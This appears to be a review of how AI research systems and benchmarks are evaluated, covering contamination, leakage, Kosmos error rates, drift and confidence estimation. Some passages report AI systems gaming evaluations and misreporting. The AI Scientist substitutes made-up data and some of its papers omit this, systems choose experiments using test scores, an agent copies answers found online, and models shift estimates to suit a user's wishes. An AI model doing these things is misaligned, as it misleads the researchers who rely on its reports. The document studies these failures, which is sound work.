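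The most direct evidence of leaked test questions comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which studied four publicly available base models. Base models have learned from large amounts of text but haven't been further trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out more test questions that weren't in the prompt. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all the options and the official answer.

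Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in this way, and the other three models reproduced none. On HumanEval, a programming test, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the problems, in one case copying the typo "examble" from the original. The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

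| Model | Average score | After marking leaked questions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjusted score can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. It can also overstate ability, because a model can remember an answer without reciting the question word for word. Reciting a question is close to proof of contamination, but a model that recites none may still have seen the test.

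Keeping the marking scheme secret isn't always enough either. When asked to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked, although its instructions didn't mention them. Across 63 tasks from the same benchmark, it stated apparent hidden rules in nine, and its predecessor did so in one. An automatic judge made those counts, so individual cases could be wrong, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

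A second way to detect contamination is to change the questions slightly and see whether the score falls. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 83.8% of attempts at 89 programming tasks, but 68.0% after testers altered the requirements or the starting code. Part of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a cleaner comparison, in which researchers wrote a faithful replica of a mathematics test and found that accuracy fell by up to 8%. According to the survey, contamination is most serious for benchmarks that ask a system to reproduce or rediscover published findings, because the papers are very probably in its training data.

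Testers often try to avoid the problem by using only material dated after a model's training cutoff, the last date covered by its training data. This is becoming harder. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of newer material, while developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot stated no cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains that a stated cutoff usually refers to the first, large stage of training, and developers may add newer material in later stages. A test is therefore safe only if nobody outside the testing team saw it before the model's release.

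AI research agents can also find a test's answers online while taking it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from six medical benchmarks and read their search logs. On one older benchmark, MedMCQA, the main agent found a page containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, and it answered more than 95% of those correctly. In one run on a question from another benchmark, MedQA, it found the answer on a homework-help site and dropped its own reasoning. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

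Wang and colleagues estimated the resulting inflation at up to 4% on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions. That estimate is shaky. The agent scored 24.8% on the whole set and 20.8% on the 77 questions where its searches hadn't turned up anything resembling benchmark pages, but a four-point gap on 77 questions could easily be chance. On MedMCQA the difference went the other way, probably because the questions differed in difficulty. The searches that found such pages are better evidence of the problem than the difference in scores.

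Recording every page the agent opens and discarding contaminated answers lets evaluators test the same system scientists use. Cutting off the agent's web access would prevent contamination, but it would test a different system.

### Data leakage in published research

Data leakage is a more general fault that affects ordinary statistical models as well as language models. It occurs when information from the test data influences how a model is trained or selected. Suppose a team trains a model to predict high blood pressure, and one of the inputs is whether the patient takes pills for it. The model will score very well but be useless for finding undiagnosed patients. Leakage also occurs if the team fills in missing values with averages over all patients before setting some aside for the test, because the training data then contain information about the test patients.

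*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found such errors in 294 papers across 17 fields. The running list on their website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers across 30 fields at its last update in May 2024. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it examined. These counts don't give the share of all papers with leakage, because they include only fields where somebody looked and found it. They do show that peer reviewers have missed the error many times.

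Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four studies that made this comparison contained leakage, and after correction the complex models did not do substantially better. Readers could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone, so detecting leakage requires the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in an information sheet arguing, step by step, that no leakage occurred. Testers of an AI system that analyses data can add a null test by shuffling the outcomes. If the system still predicted them accurately, that would be a sign of leakage.

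### Discoveries that were already in print

One response to contamination is to test a system on questions that scientists have only just answered or haven't answered yet. Two well-known cases show that this requires carefully checking what was already public.

Stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs build their own protein shells, in which they move between bacteria. To get into a new cell they need a tail, which they take from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A team at Imperial College London, led by José Penadés and Tiago da Costa, had worked out why the same cf-PICIs turn up in many different species of bacteria, but hadn't published the answer because a patent was pending. Google's researchers and the Imperial team asked Co-Scientist the same question. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*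 that they designed the test this way because a new AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate.

Co-Scientist proposed that the elements use tails from many kinds of phage, which lets them enter many kinds of bacteria. This matched the team's own unpublished conclusion. A later paper on the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), describes the proposal as independent and lists it among its real-world validations.

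Much of the answer, though not all of it, was already in print. Co-Scientist had the team's 2023 paper showing that these elements take phage tails. When they published it, the researchers thought an element could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell, but they later found that it can also pick up tails floating outside. *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a New Scientist article reposted by Kowatek, suggests that Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it missed the apparent limitation that had held the researchers back. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine.

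Penadés also said that none of the other AI systems the team tried found the answer, and that some failed even when given the paper describing it. So the remaining step wasn't trivial. But the people who chose the question knew it had a neat answer, and according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received da Costa's research question, introduction and list of references. An introduction by someone who already knows the answer tends to lead towards it. The case is good evidence that the system can combine published findings into a correct hypothesis, but a single success on a question chosen this way is almost no evidence of how often its hypotheses are right.

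The second case concerns the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted on X that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a published solution. Weil deleted the post.

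GPT-5's answers were correct, and finding forgotten papers is useful, but the solutions it found in the literature were mistakenly treated as new discoveries. A proof assistant would not have caught this mistake, because the proofs were sound. Anyone who uses "unsolved" problems as test cases therefore has to search for existing solutions first, including those in old papers or stated in different terms.

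### Four kinds of clean test

Testers have at least four ways to get cases that a system can't simply remember. Each supports a different conclusion.

| Test | Who knows the answer | What a good score shows | Main weakness | Cases available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic task | The tester, who built it | The system finds effects of the planted kind, with a measured false-alarm rate | Real effects may look different | Thousands |
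| Unpublished result | The team that found it | The system can reach a real finding from public evidence | Teams tend to offer neat successes, and each case works once | A handful |
| Secretly planted signal | A few insiders | The whole group, people included, notices and interprets the signal correctly | Insiders can plant only what they can imagine | One or two |
| Blind community contest | Nobody taking part | How systems compare on real new cases | Needs many answers of the same form within months | About a hundred per round |

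Only synthetic tasks, such as Liu's simulated investment returns, can supply large numbers of cases with no effect, so they are the natural way to measure false alarms.

The best-known secret test took place at LIGO, one of the successors to Weber's bars, an American observatory that searches for gravitational waves with lasers and mirrors. In September 2010 a small group there moved the mirrors to imitate a wave from two colliding objects. Everyone on the project knew this might happen at some point, but only that group knew it had. The analysts noticed the signal within minutes, estimated that noise would produce one as strong only about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 the project's leaders revealed to several hundred colleagues that the group had planted the signal.

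The exercise tested people as well as the detector, because they had to decide whether the evidence was good enough, check for faults and agree on what to claim while believing that the signal might be real. Its weakness, which Collins had identified, is that it assumes pushing the mirrors has the same effect as a wave. Physicists understand LIGO's mirrors well enough for that to be a safe assumption. A laboratory could similarly hide an altered dataset among the real ones that its AI system analyses, and learn whether the system and the staff each caught the problem. It would have to repeat the exercise, though, because one success on a strong signal is little evidence of how they would handle weak ones.

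Community contests can use unpublished experimental results as test cases. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not published, or will soon determine. Entrants receive only each protein's amino acid sequence and submit predicted structures before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing who made them. When AlphaFold2 scored far above the other entrants in 2020, nobody could plausibly attribute its success to having seen the answers.

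Repeated rounds also show where systems are still weak. In the 2024 round, predictions of single proteins were mostly very good, but predictions of RNA molecules were much poorer unless a similar structure was already known. Entrants can't leave out their failures because CASP records every prediction before the answers appear.

Few fields can copy CASP exactly, because it relies on protein laboratories that steadily produce undisputed answers in a standard form, regardless of what the entrants predict. A contest on new hypotheses would need laboratories to agree in advance to test all the proposals or a random sample, including those that look unpromising. Otherwise, a good idea ranked too low would go unnoticed.

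### How many clean cases are enough

A tester who finds no errors can't conclude that there are none. If a system's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* of them right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean test cases with no errors, about 473 with one error, or about 628 with two.

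Many published checks fall well short of this. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that proposes research ideas, was tested on papers published on or after 1 January 2026. Its developers asked each underlying model about ten of those papers and found no reliable recall. With only ten papers checked, a model could still recall up to about 26% of the full set. The developers acknowledge that the check couldn't detect vaguer kinds of memory. Co-Scientist's single success on the bacterial question gives an upper bound of 95% on its error rate for such questions, which is too high to be useful.

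Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get 300 cases in a row right, and so pass, only about 22% of the time. A laboratory that wants good systems to pass should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many errors to allow.

The cases also have to be independent. If a tester writes ten questions about each of 30 papers, and a system that misreads a paper gets all ten wrong, the 300 questions provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate is near 10%. Contamination also reduces the effective number of cases. If a third of 300 independent questions had leaked, a perfect score on the remaining 200 would establish an error rate below 1.5%, not 1%.

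### The literature as a biased reference

The published literature is the largest source of questions with known answers, but scientists publish positive results more readily than null ones. Suppose laboratories test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and their experiments always give the right answer. If they publish 90% of the positive results and 30% of the null ones, journals will contain 18 positive results and 24 null ones. About 43% of the published hypotheses would then be true, compared with 20% of all those tested. An AI system that was perfectly calibrated on the published hypotheses would be about twice as confident as it should be about new hypotheses from the same laboratories.

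*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) estimates the size of this distortion as a "null result gap" between the published record and a complete one. It puts the gap at about 0.60 for drug discovery, 0.56 for psychology and 0.35 for cancer biology. An AI research system can widen the gap at several stages, since it retrieves mostly positive papers, generates hypotheses that resemble them, and may then judge its own proposals by the same literature. Chauhan calculates that a typical three-stage system would multiply the distortion by 2.18. That number depends on first-order estimates of how much each stage adds, so it is better read as an argument that these systems increase the distortion than as a measurement of how much.

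Because of publication bias, a test set drawn from published findings contains few hypotheses that failed. It can therefore measure how often a system recognises true hypotheses, but it gives little evidence of how often the system endorses false ones. A system that approved every hypothesis would score very well on such a set.

Chauhan proposes databases of null results, partly to train AI. Null results that everyone can train on soon stop working as a test, so contributing laboratories would have to choose between the two uses. A laboratory could keep some failed experiments from its own notebooks out of the database and use them as test cases. These experiments are as reliable as the laboratory's other work, no model has seen them, and they supply the negative results that journals lack.

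## Does a measured error rate hold for the next claim?

The error rate measured on a system's past claims can tell a scientist how likely the next claim is to be wrong only if that claim comes from the same system, working under the same conditions on the same mix of questions. Several evaluations of AI research systems are detailed enough to show what happens when one of these changes.

### The Kosmos evaluation

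The closest thing to a published error profile for an AI research system is for Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and searching the literature. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and produces three or four reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge each as supported or refuted. The experts didn't see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it themselves.

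They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. Mitchener and colleagues give the rates for each claim type only as percentages, but just one set of whole numbers fits them:

| Claim type | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |

Kosmos's synthesis statements were probably less accurate than its other two types, since chance would rarely produce so large a gap. But 19 statements are too few to tell whether its interpretations are wrong most of the time or right three times out of four. Mitchener and colleagues think synthesis is weaker because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

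Overall accuracy depends on the mix of statement types. If half the statements in a report were syntheses and the rest were split evenly between analysis and literature, the same three rates would give an overall accuracy of about 71%.

If a conclusion rests on ten statements, each 79.4% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.794¹⁰, or about 10%. Each discovery that Kosmos describes contains about 25 claims, so on average about five would be wrong. The errors are probably not independent, because one mistake in preparing the data can spoil every statement computed from it. In that case some discoveries contain many errors and others none, and a reader can't tell from the average which kind they have.

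Errors that occur together also make the evaluation less precise than one with 102 independent statements, because its statements came from only three reports. If statements in the same report tended even slightly to be right or wrong together (a correlation of 0.1), the 102 statements would give about as much information as 24 independent ones. The 95% interval for the overall rate would widen from 71–86% to about 60–91%.

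Edison Scientific ran the evaluation itself. Mitchener and colleagues describe the evaluators as independent, but their list of contributions credits ten of the paper's authors, one of them at the company, with evaluating Kosmos's output. The list doesn't specify who judged the 102 statements. When an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it or added information and asked for a definite answer, but users have to judge the original wording.

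The company also prepared the inputs with care. Kosmos had earlier miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a solar cell's quality, from raw data. For a later run on solar cells, the company therefore instructed it to prefer the values in a summary table over the raw data wherever the two differed. This is a reasonable way to correct a known error, but a user who had only the raw data or didn't know about the problem could not have used it.

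### An outside audit in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who work outside the company, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. In a dataset with thousands of genes, many will correlate with any outcome by chance, so the researchers rebuilt each analysis and checked whether Kosmos's genes did better than genes picked at random.

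| Hypothesis | Data | Comparison with random genes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA damage genes predicts the response of genes controlled by p53, a tumour-suppressing protein | 4 cell lines | 76% of random five-gene sets correlated at least as strongly | Refuted |
| Two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how strongly groups of other genes respond | 16 breast cancer cell lines | 34% of random genes did as well as OGT, and 0.39% did as well as CDO1 | Supported, for CDO1 |
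| A set of 12 genes predicts the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Ranked patients better than 98% of random sets, but 37% showed as large a difference in risk | Ambiguous |

The first hypothesis remains untested, so "refuted" is too strong. If every ordering of four cell lines is equally likely, two measures will rank them in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order one time in twelve, or about 8% of the time. Four lines could therefore hardly have produced a result significant at the 5% level, even if the hypothesis were true. Presenting it as a finding, as Kosmos did, was still unjustified.

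The verdict on CDO1 may be too generous. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes (0.39%) did as well as CDO1. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the whole dataset for strong correlations, it was almost bound to find a gene that good. Nusrat and Nusrat point out that Kosmos also drew on published work about metabolism and stress, which makes a lucky find less likely. But they acknowledge that they tested the hypotheses on the same data Kosmos had used. Measuring CDO1 in new cell lines would be a better test.

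One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The count is also debatable, because treating OGT and CDO1 as separate hypotheses gives one success in four. The audit doesn't contradict the 79.4% figure, which concerns individual statements, because most statements in a report could be accurate while its main hypothesis was false. The audit is more useful for showing that a simple comparison with random genes can separate hypotheses that Kosmos explains equally fluently.

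### Flaws in how a result was chosen

Kosmos's evaluators judged finished statements, but a system can also mislead by choosing which experiments to run and report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for this directly in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They studied Agent Laboratory and the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it.

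To rule out contamination, Luo and colleagues invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. The research system has to develop a method that learns the rule from examples. Because the researchers controlled the data, they could look separately for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, data leakage, misusing metrics, and picking results after seeing them.

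The two systems often chose benchmarks for reasons that had little to do with the benchmarks' merits. When offered 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist made 18% of its choices from the easiest group when it was given only the datasets' names, but 47% when it was also given the best previous scores, which were higher on easy datasets. Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended on which one the instructions listed first. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately chose the more flattering metric.

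To test for data leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a score much above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest that the system had looked at the test data. They found no leakage in either system. Some secondary accounts of the paper get this wrong, perhaps because four of the AI Scientist's 20 runs reported scores between 97% and 100%. In those runs, the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Some of the finished papers did not mention this.

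Both systems used test scores to choose what to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data, the data researchers may properly use to choose between methods. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment appeared to have the worst test result, and left everything else unchanged. A sound selection step would have made the same choices.

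| Experiment selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting a method this way makes its reported score a poor guide to future performance. Suppose five methods are all truly 70% accurate, and a system tests each on a separate set of 100 cases. Their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will average about 75%. On the next 100 cases, the method with the highest score should score about 70%.

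Readers could rarely have detected these flaws. For each pitfall, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the flaw, and asked a language model to identify the flawed ones. From the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, which Google's Chain-of-Evidence standard also relies on, it was right 74% of the time. It caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. At these rates, if only 10 projects in 100 had a flaw, the model would flag about 8 of them and 27 sound ones. The 74% may also be too high, because Luo and colleagues inserted some of the flaws by hand and altered the logs to match.

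How far an auditor searches also affects the error rate it reports. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit with a fixed budget that left 198 records of claims and their evidence unresolved. A stronger model with web access rechecked them, found support for 135, judged that 35 had strayed from their evidence, and left 28 open. Counting all 198 as errors would have badly overstated the error rate, and ignoring them would have missed those 35.

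### Equal scores, different errors

Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly may be right about the same 70, or may have as few as 40 correct answers in common. Duede argues that models can score equally and then behave differently, which implies that this difference will matter in use. Yet scientists often choose a model by its benchmark score and assume that another model with the same score would do just as well.

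Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Pairs of models with comparable scores gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

They then simulated how such differences affect research. In the simulation, a model reads 10,000 patient records and labels which patients had a bad reaction to a drug, and a researcher uses those labels to estimate the drug's effect. The true effect, on the scale of the statistical model, is 1.0.

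| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly misses reactions in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly misses reactions in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate labellers gave larger errors in the drug's estimated risk because their mistakes depended on whether the patient had taken the drug. One made the drug look safer than it is, and the other made it look more dangerous. The researcher would notice this only by checking the labels separately for patients who took the drug and patients who didn't.

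Yang and Wang found similar effects in real studies. In a trial of a reading programme in American schools, trained people had scored the pupils' essays, and the estimated benefit from their scores was 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the essays instead, and the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate. When they did the same with a study of Russian television news, some models reversed the direction of the result. These comparisons show that replacing one good model with another can change a study's conclusion, but they don't establish which estimates were wrong, because the human scores are an imperfect reference.

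### Hints and choices that move a result

An analysis should give the same result whatever its user hopes to find. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this on simulated hospital prices before and after a merger. They built the data so that the merger raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others. A sound standard analysis that averages over all departments and months gives an increase of about 2%. They asked 14 AI models to analyse the data, using either a neutral prompt ("I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger") or one that stated a wish to show that prices rose or that they did not.

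Models that were more accurate under the neutral request tended to shift their estimates more when the user wanted to show no rise. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut theirs sharply. Allen and Peterson argue that even if a user who writes "I want to show" is asking for a one-sided presentation, the model may present its findings however the user likes but should not change its estimate.

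The evidence that better models are more easily swayed is weaker than the evidence that hints affect estimates. Allen and Peterson measured each shift as a fraction of the model's neutral estimate. A drop of one percentage point therefore counts as a 50% shift for a model that starts at 2%, but only about a 7% shift for one that starts at a badly wrong 15%. This can make an inaccurate model look steady.

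*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which four models ran about 5,000 analyses of three datasets. The prompts ranged from asking agents to doubt the hypothesis to explicitly telling them to look for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect. This suggests that asking agents for a result distorts their analyses more than telling them what to expect, but that may not always hold. In Liu's investment experiment, a sentence about earlier findings nearly doubled how often Claude Opus 5.5 reported success.

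Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor check whether the analyses were valid. It rejected a third, but the differences persisted among the rest. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, similarly found that agents assigned different beliefs reported opposing conclusions from the same data. Most of the reports looked competent when taken alone. An AI review of methods passed 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 78%.

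To confirm some of Kosmos's discoveries, Edison Scientific checked them on independent data. It also told its own data analysis agent what Kosmos had claimed and had it test the claim five times. In two such cases on the original data, all five runs supported the claim. Repeating the test would expose a result that appeared only by luck in one run, but not a flaw that the agent repeats every time or a bias towards the claim in its instructions.

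Results also vary without any hint. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports on 150 agents that analysed the same New York Stock Exchange data, 100 using Claude Sonnet and 50 using Claude Opus. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one family of measures and all the Opus agents chose another.

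Bertran and colleagues recommend running an agent many times and reporting the whole spread of results, which is much better than reporting one run. But if every Opus agent makes the same choice, fifty runs show only the variation around that choice. The 150 agents also never proposed some of the options that human researchers suggested. A useful spread should therefore include several models and some analyses designed by people.

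A record of an agent's choices may not explain why its estimates vary, either. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), 15 recorded decisions accounted for 22% of the variation in estimates within a run of OpenAI's Codex, but only 1% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 2% for human teams.

### Drift: when the system changes under the same name

Even if the questions and instructions stay the same, the provider may change the system. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine companies disclose about changes to the models they offer through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use a model. Many models have both an alias, such as "gpt-5", which leads to whichever version the company currently recommends, and a snapshot name, which refers to one fixed version. Choosing the snapshot is called pinning.

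All nine companies offered dated or numbered model names, and five documented names that users could pin. Only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model covered by the company's published safety evaluation. One person scored the companies from public documents, and a co-author audited the evidence.

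Pinning a model version helps, but the model's behavior can still change. Anthropic states that it doesn't alter the weights or configuration of a model with an existing identifier. However, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a pinned Claude model used extended reasoning in 59% of repeated trials in June and in all of the trials run later. One measure of bias fell by half while a related one stayed the same, so the change might not have shown up in an overall score.

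The most dramatic but less certain example comes from *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which reports an experiment on how AI evaluators influence other agents. The researchers ran it eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June with the same pinned version of GPT-4o. The main measure averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. They consider an unannounced update to the model the only plausible explanation, but a fault in their own software, such as a failure to read replies in a slightly new format, could also produce eight exact zeros.

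An update that improves average accuracy can still harm a particular user. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and its successor corrects 100 of the old errors but misses 50 questions that the old model got right. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, yet a laboratory that relies on answers like those 50 is worse off. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research that found this pattern in practice. A laboratory that retests a system after an update should therefore check which answers changed as well as compare the totals.

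The software around a model can matter more than its version. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* describes a benchmark of 100 biomedical data analysis tasks, scored out of 100. Running GPT-5.4 in a different agent program changed its score by 13.5 points, while moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 changed the score by 3.8. A record of the system under test therefore has to name the agent program and its version as well as the model.

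Companies also withdraw models, after which nobody can repeat the original measurements. Luo and colleagues had to use a different model to write the AI Scientist's code when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was retired during their study. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends models with downloadable weights, because researchers can keep a known version indefinitely. This protects against silent updates, but laboratories that use such models may have to give up the strongest ones available.

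### What late-2026 evaluations add

The Kosmos figures describe an older version of the system. In May 2026 Edison Scientific described a new Kosmos, built around a single agent that writes code and talks to the user as it works. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, call the system from the 2025 paper "Legacy Kosmos". Because the product's name is unchanged, a scientist could easily quote 79.4% for the new system, which nobody measured. Edison Scientific's *FAQ* gives a vaguer current figure, putting expert agreement with its agents' data analysis "above 75%".

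Luo and colleagues' selection rates and audit scores also come from 2025 systems, and newer models have overtaken the ones that Bertran and colleagues and Allen and Peterson tested. The exact percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied to current systems. The underlying problems have persisted, though, as Liu's results with Opus 5.5 show for hints.

Newer evaluations use much longer tasks. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) describes 20 tasks taken from published studies in computational biology. For each task, the agent receives the raw data, a research objective and a general plan. It must produce between 4 and 14 data products, such as tables of active genes, and its score is the share it faithfully reproduces. In August, the best of the 13 models averaged 0.48 across the tasks. By mid-October, according to Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon led with 0.523, followed by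 Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.515 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.502.

Newer versions did not always score higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.406, while the older Opus 4.8 scored 0.460, though a difference that small on 20 tasks could be chance. Models with similar averages also failed on different tasks. GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 had nearly equal overall scores, but on a study of gene control in fruit flies, GLM scored 0.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.25.

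BixBench3 also offers some evidence on whether errors are independent. Across all the models, products made directly from the raw data scored 0.30 on average, and those that needed three or more stages of analysis scored 0.24. If each stage succeeded 30% of the time independently of the others, only about 3% of three-stage products would be right. The much smaller decline suggests that successes and failures cluster, with some runs getting most of a chain right and others almost none. The comparison is rough because the products also vary in difficulty, but it does suggest that multiplying error rates, as in the 10% calculation for Kosmos, can make long analyses look less reliable than they are.

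A score on BixBench3 can't replace the 79.4%, because reproducing an entire data product is much harder than writing one accurate sentence. The benchmark also prescribes the methods, so it doesn't test whether an agent would choose good ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* leaves that choice to the agent, which has to recover a study's scientific conclusion from raw or nearly raw data. The best systems succeeded in 16 of 63 runs. This task is closer to synthesis, the type of claim on which Kosmos did worst, but the benchmark measures how often agents reach a known conclusion. A scientist reading a new Kosmos report needs to know how often its conclusions are true, but the 11 correct statements out of 19 came from the system that the company has replaced.

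## Can an AI system say how uncertain its claims are?

A scientist can't use an error rate measured on an old version of Kosmos to decide which statements in a new report to doubt. A confidence level for each statement would help, and most AI systems will give one when asked. These numbers are useful only if they are generally higher for claims that turn out to be true, and they would be more useful if they were also calibrated.

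### Where the confidence comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a guess among four options. This method works even with commercial models whose internal calculations customers can't see. But a stated probability is generated text, so it may depend on the wording of the request. Some models also use the scale crudely. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), a study of forecasts about whether cancer trials would be completed, DeepSeek's model answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials.

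Researchers can also estimate confidence from the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. This is harder for whole sentences because, as *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) points out, the probabilities apply to tokens, not to claims. "The drug slows scarring" and "scarring progresses more slowly on the drug" make the same claim, but the model divides its probability among these and every other wording. Many companies also don't release these probabilities.

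A third method is to ask the same question many times and see how far the answers agree. *Predictive Credit* (2026) cites a version called semantic entropy, by Farquhar and colleagues, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning and ignores differences in wording. Suppose that six of ten answers say a drug slows scarring, three say it has no effect and one says it speeds scarring up. The entropy is

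−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 1.10 if they were split evenly among the three.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. The cancer study ran its forecasts six times for a subset of 150 trials. On 21% of those trials, DeepSeek's forecast jumped between 0 and 100, so a user who asked once would have seen a completely certain forecast that another run could reverse. But agreement between runs doesn't rule out errors that the model makes every time.

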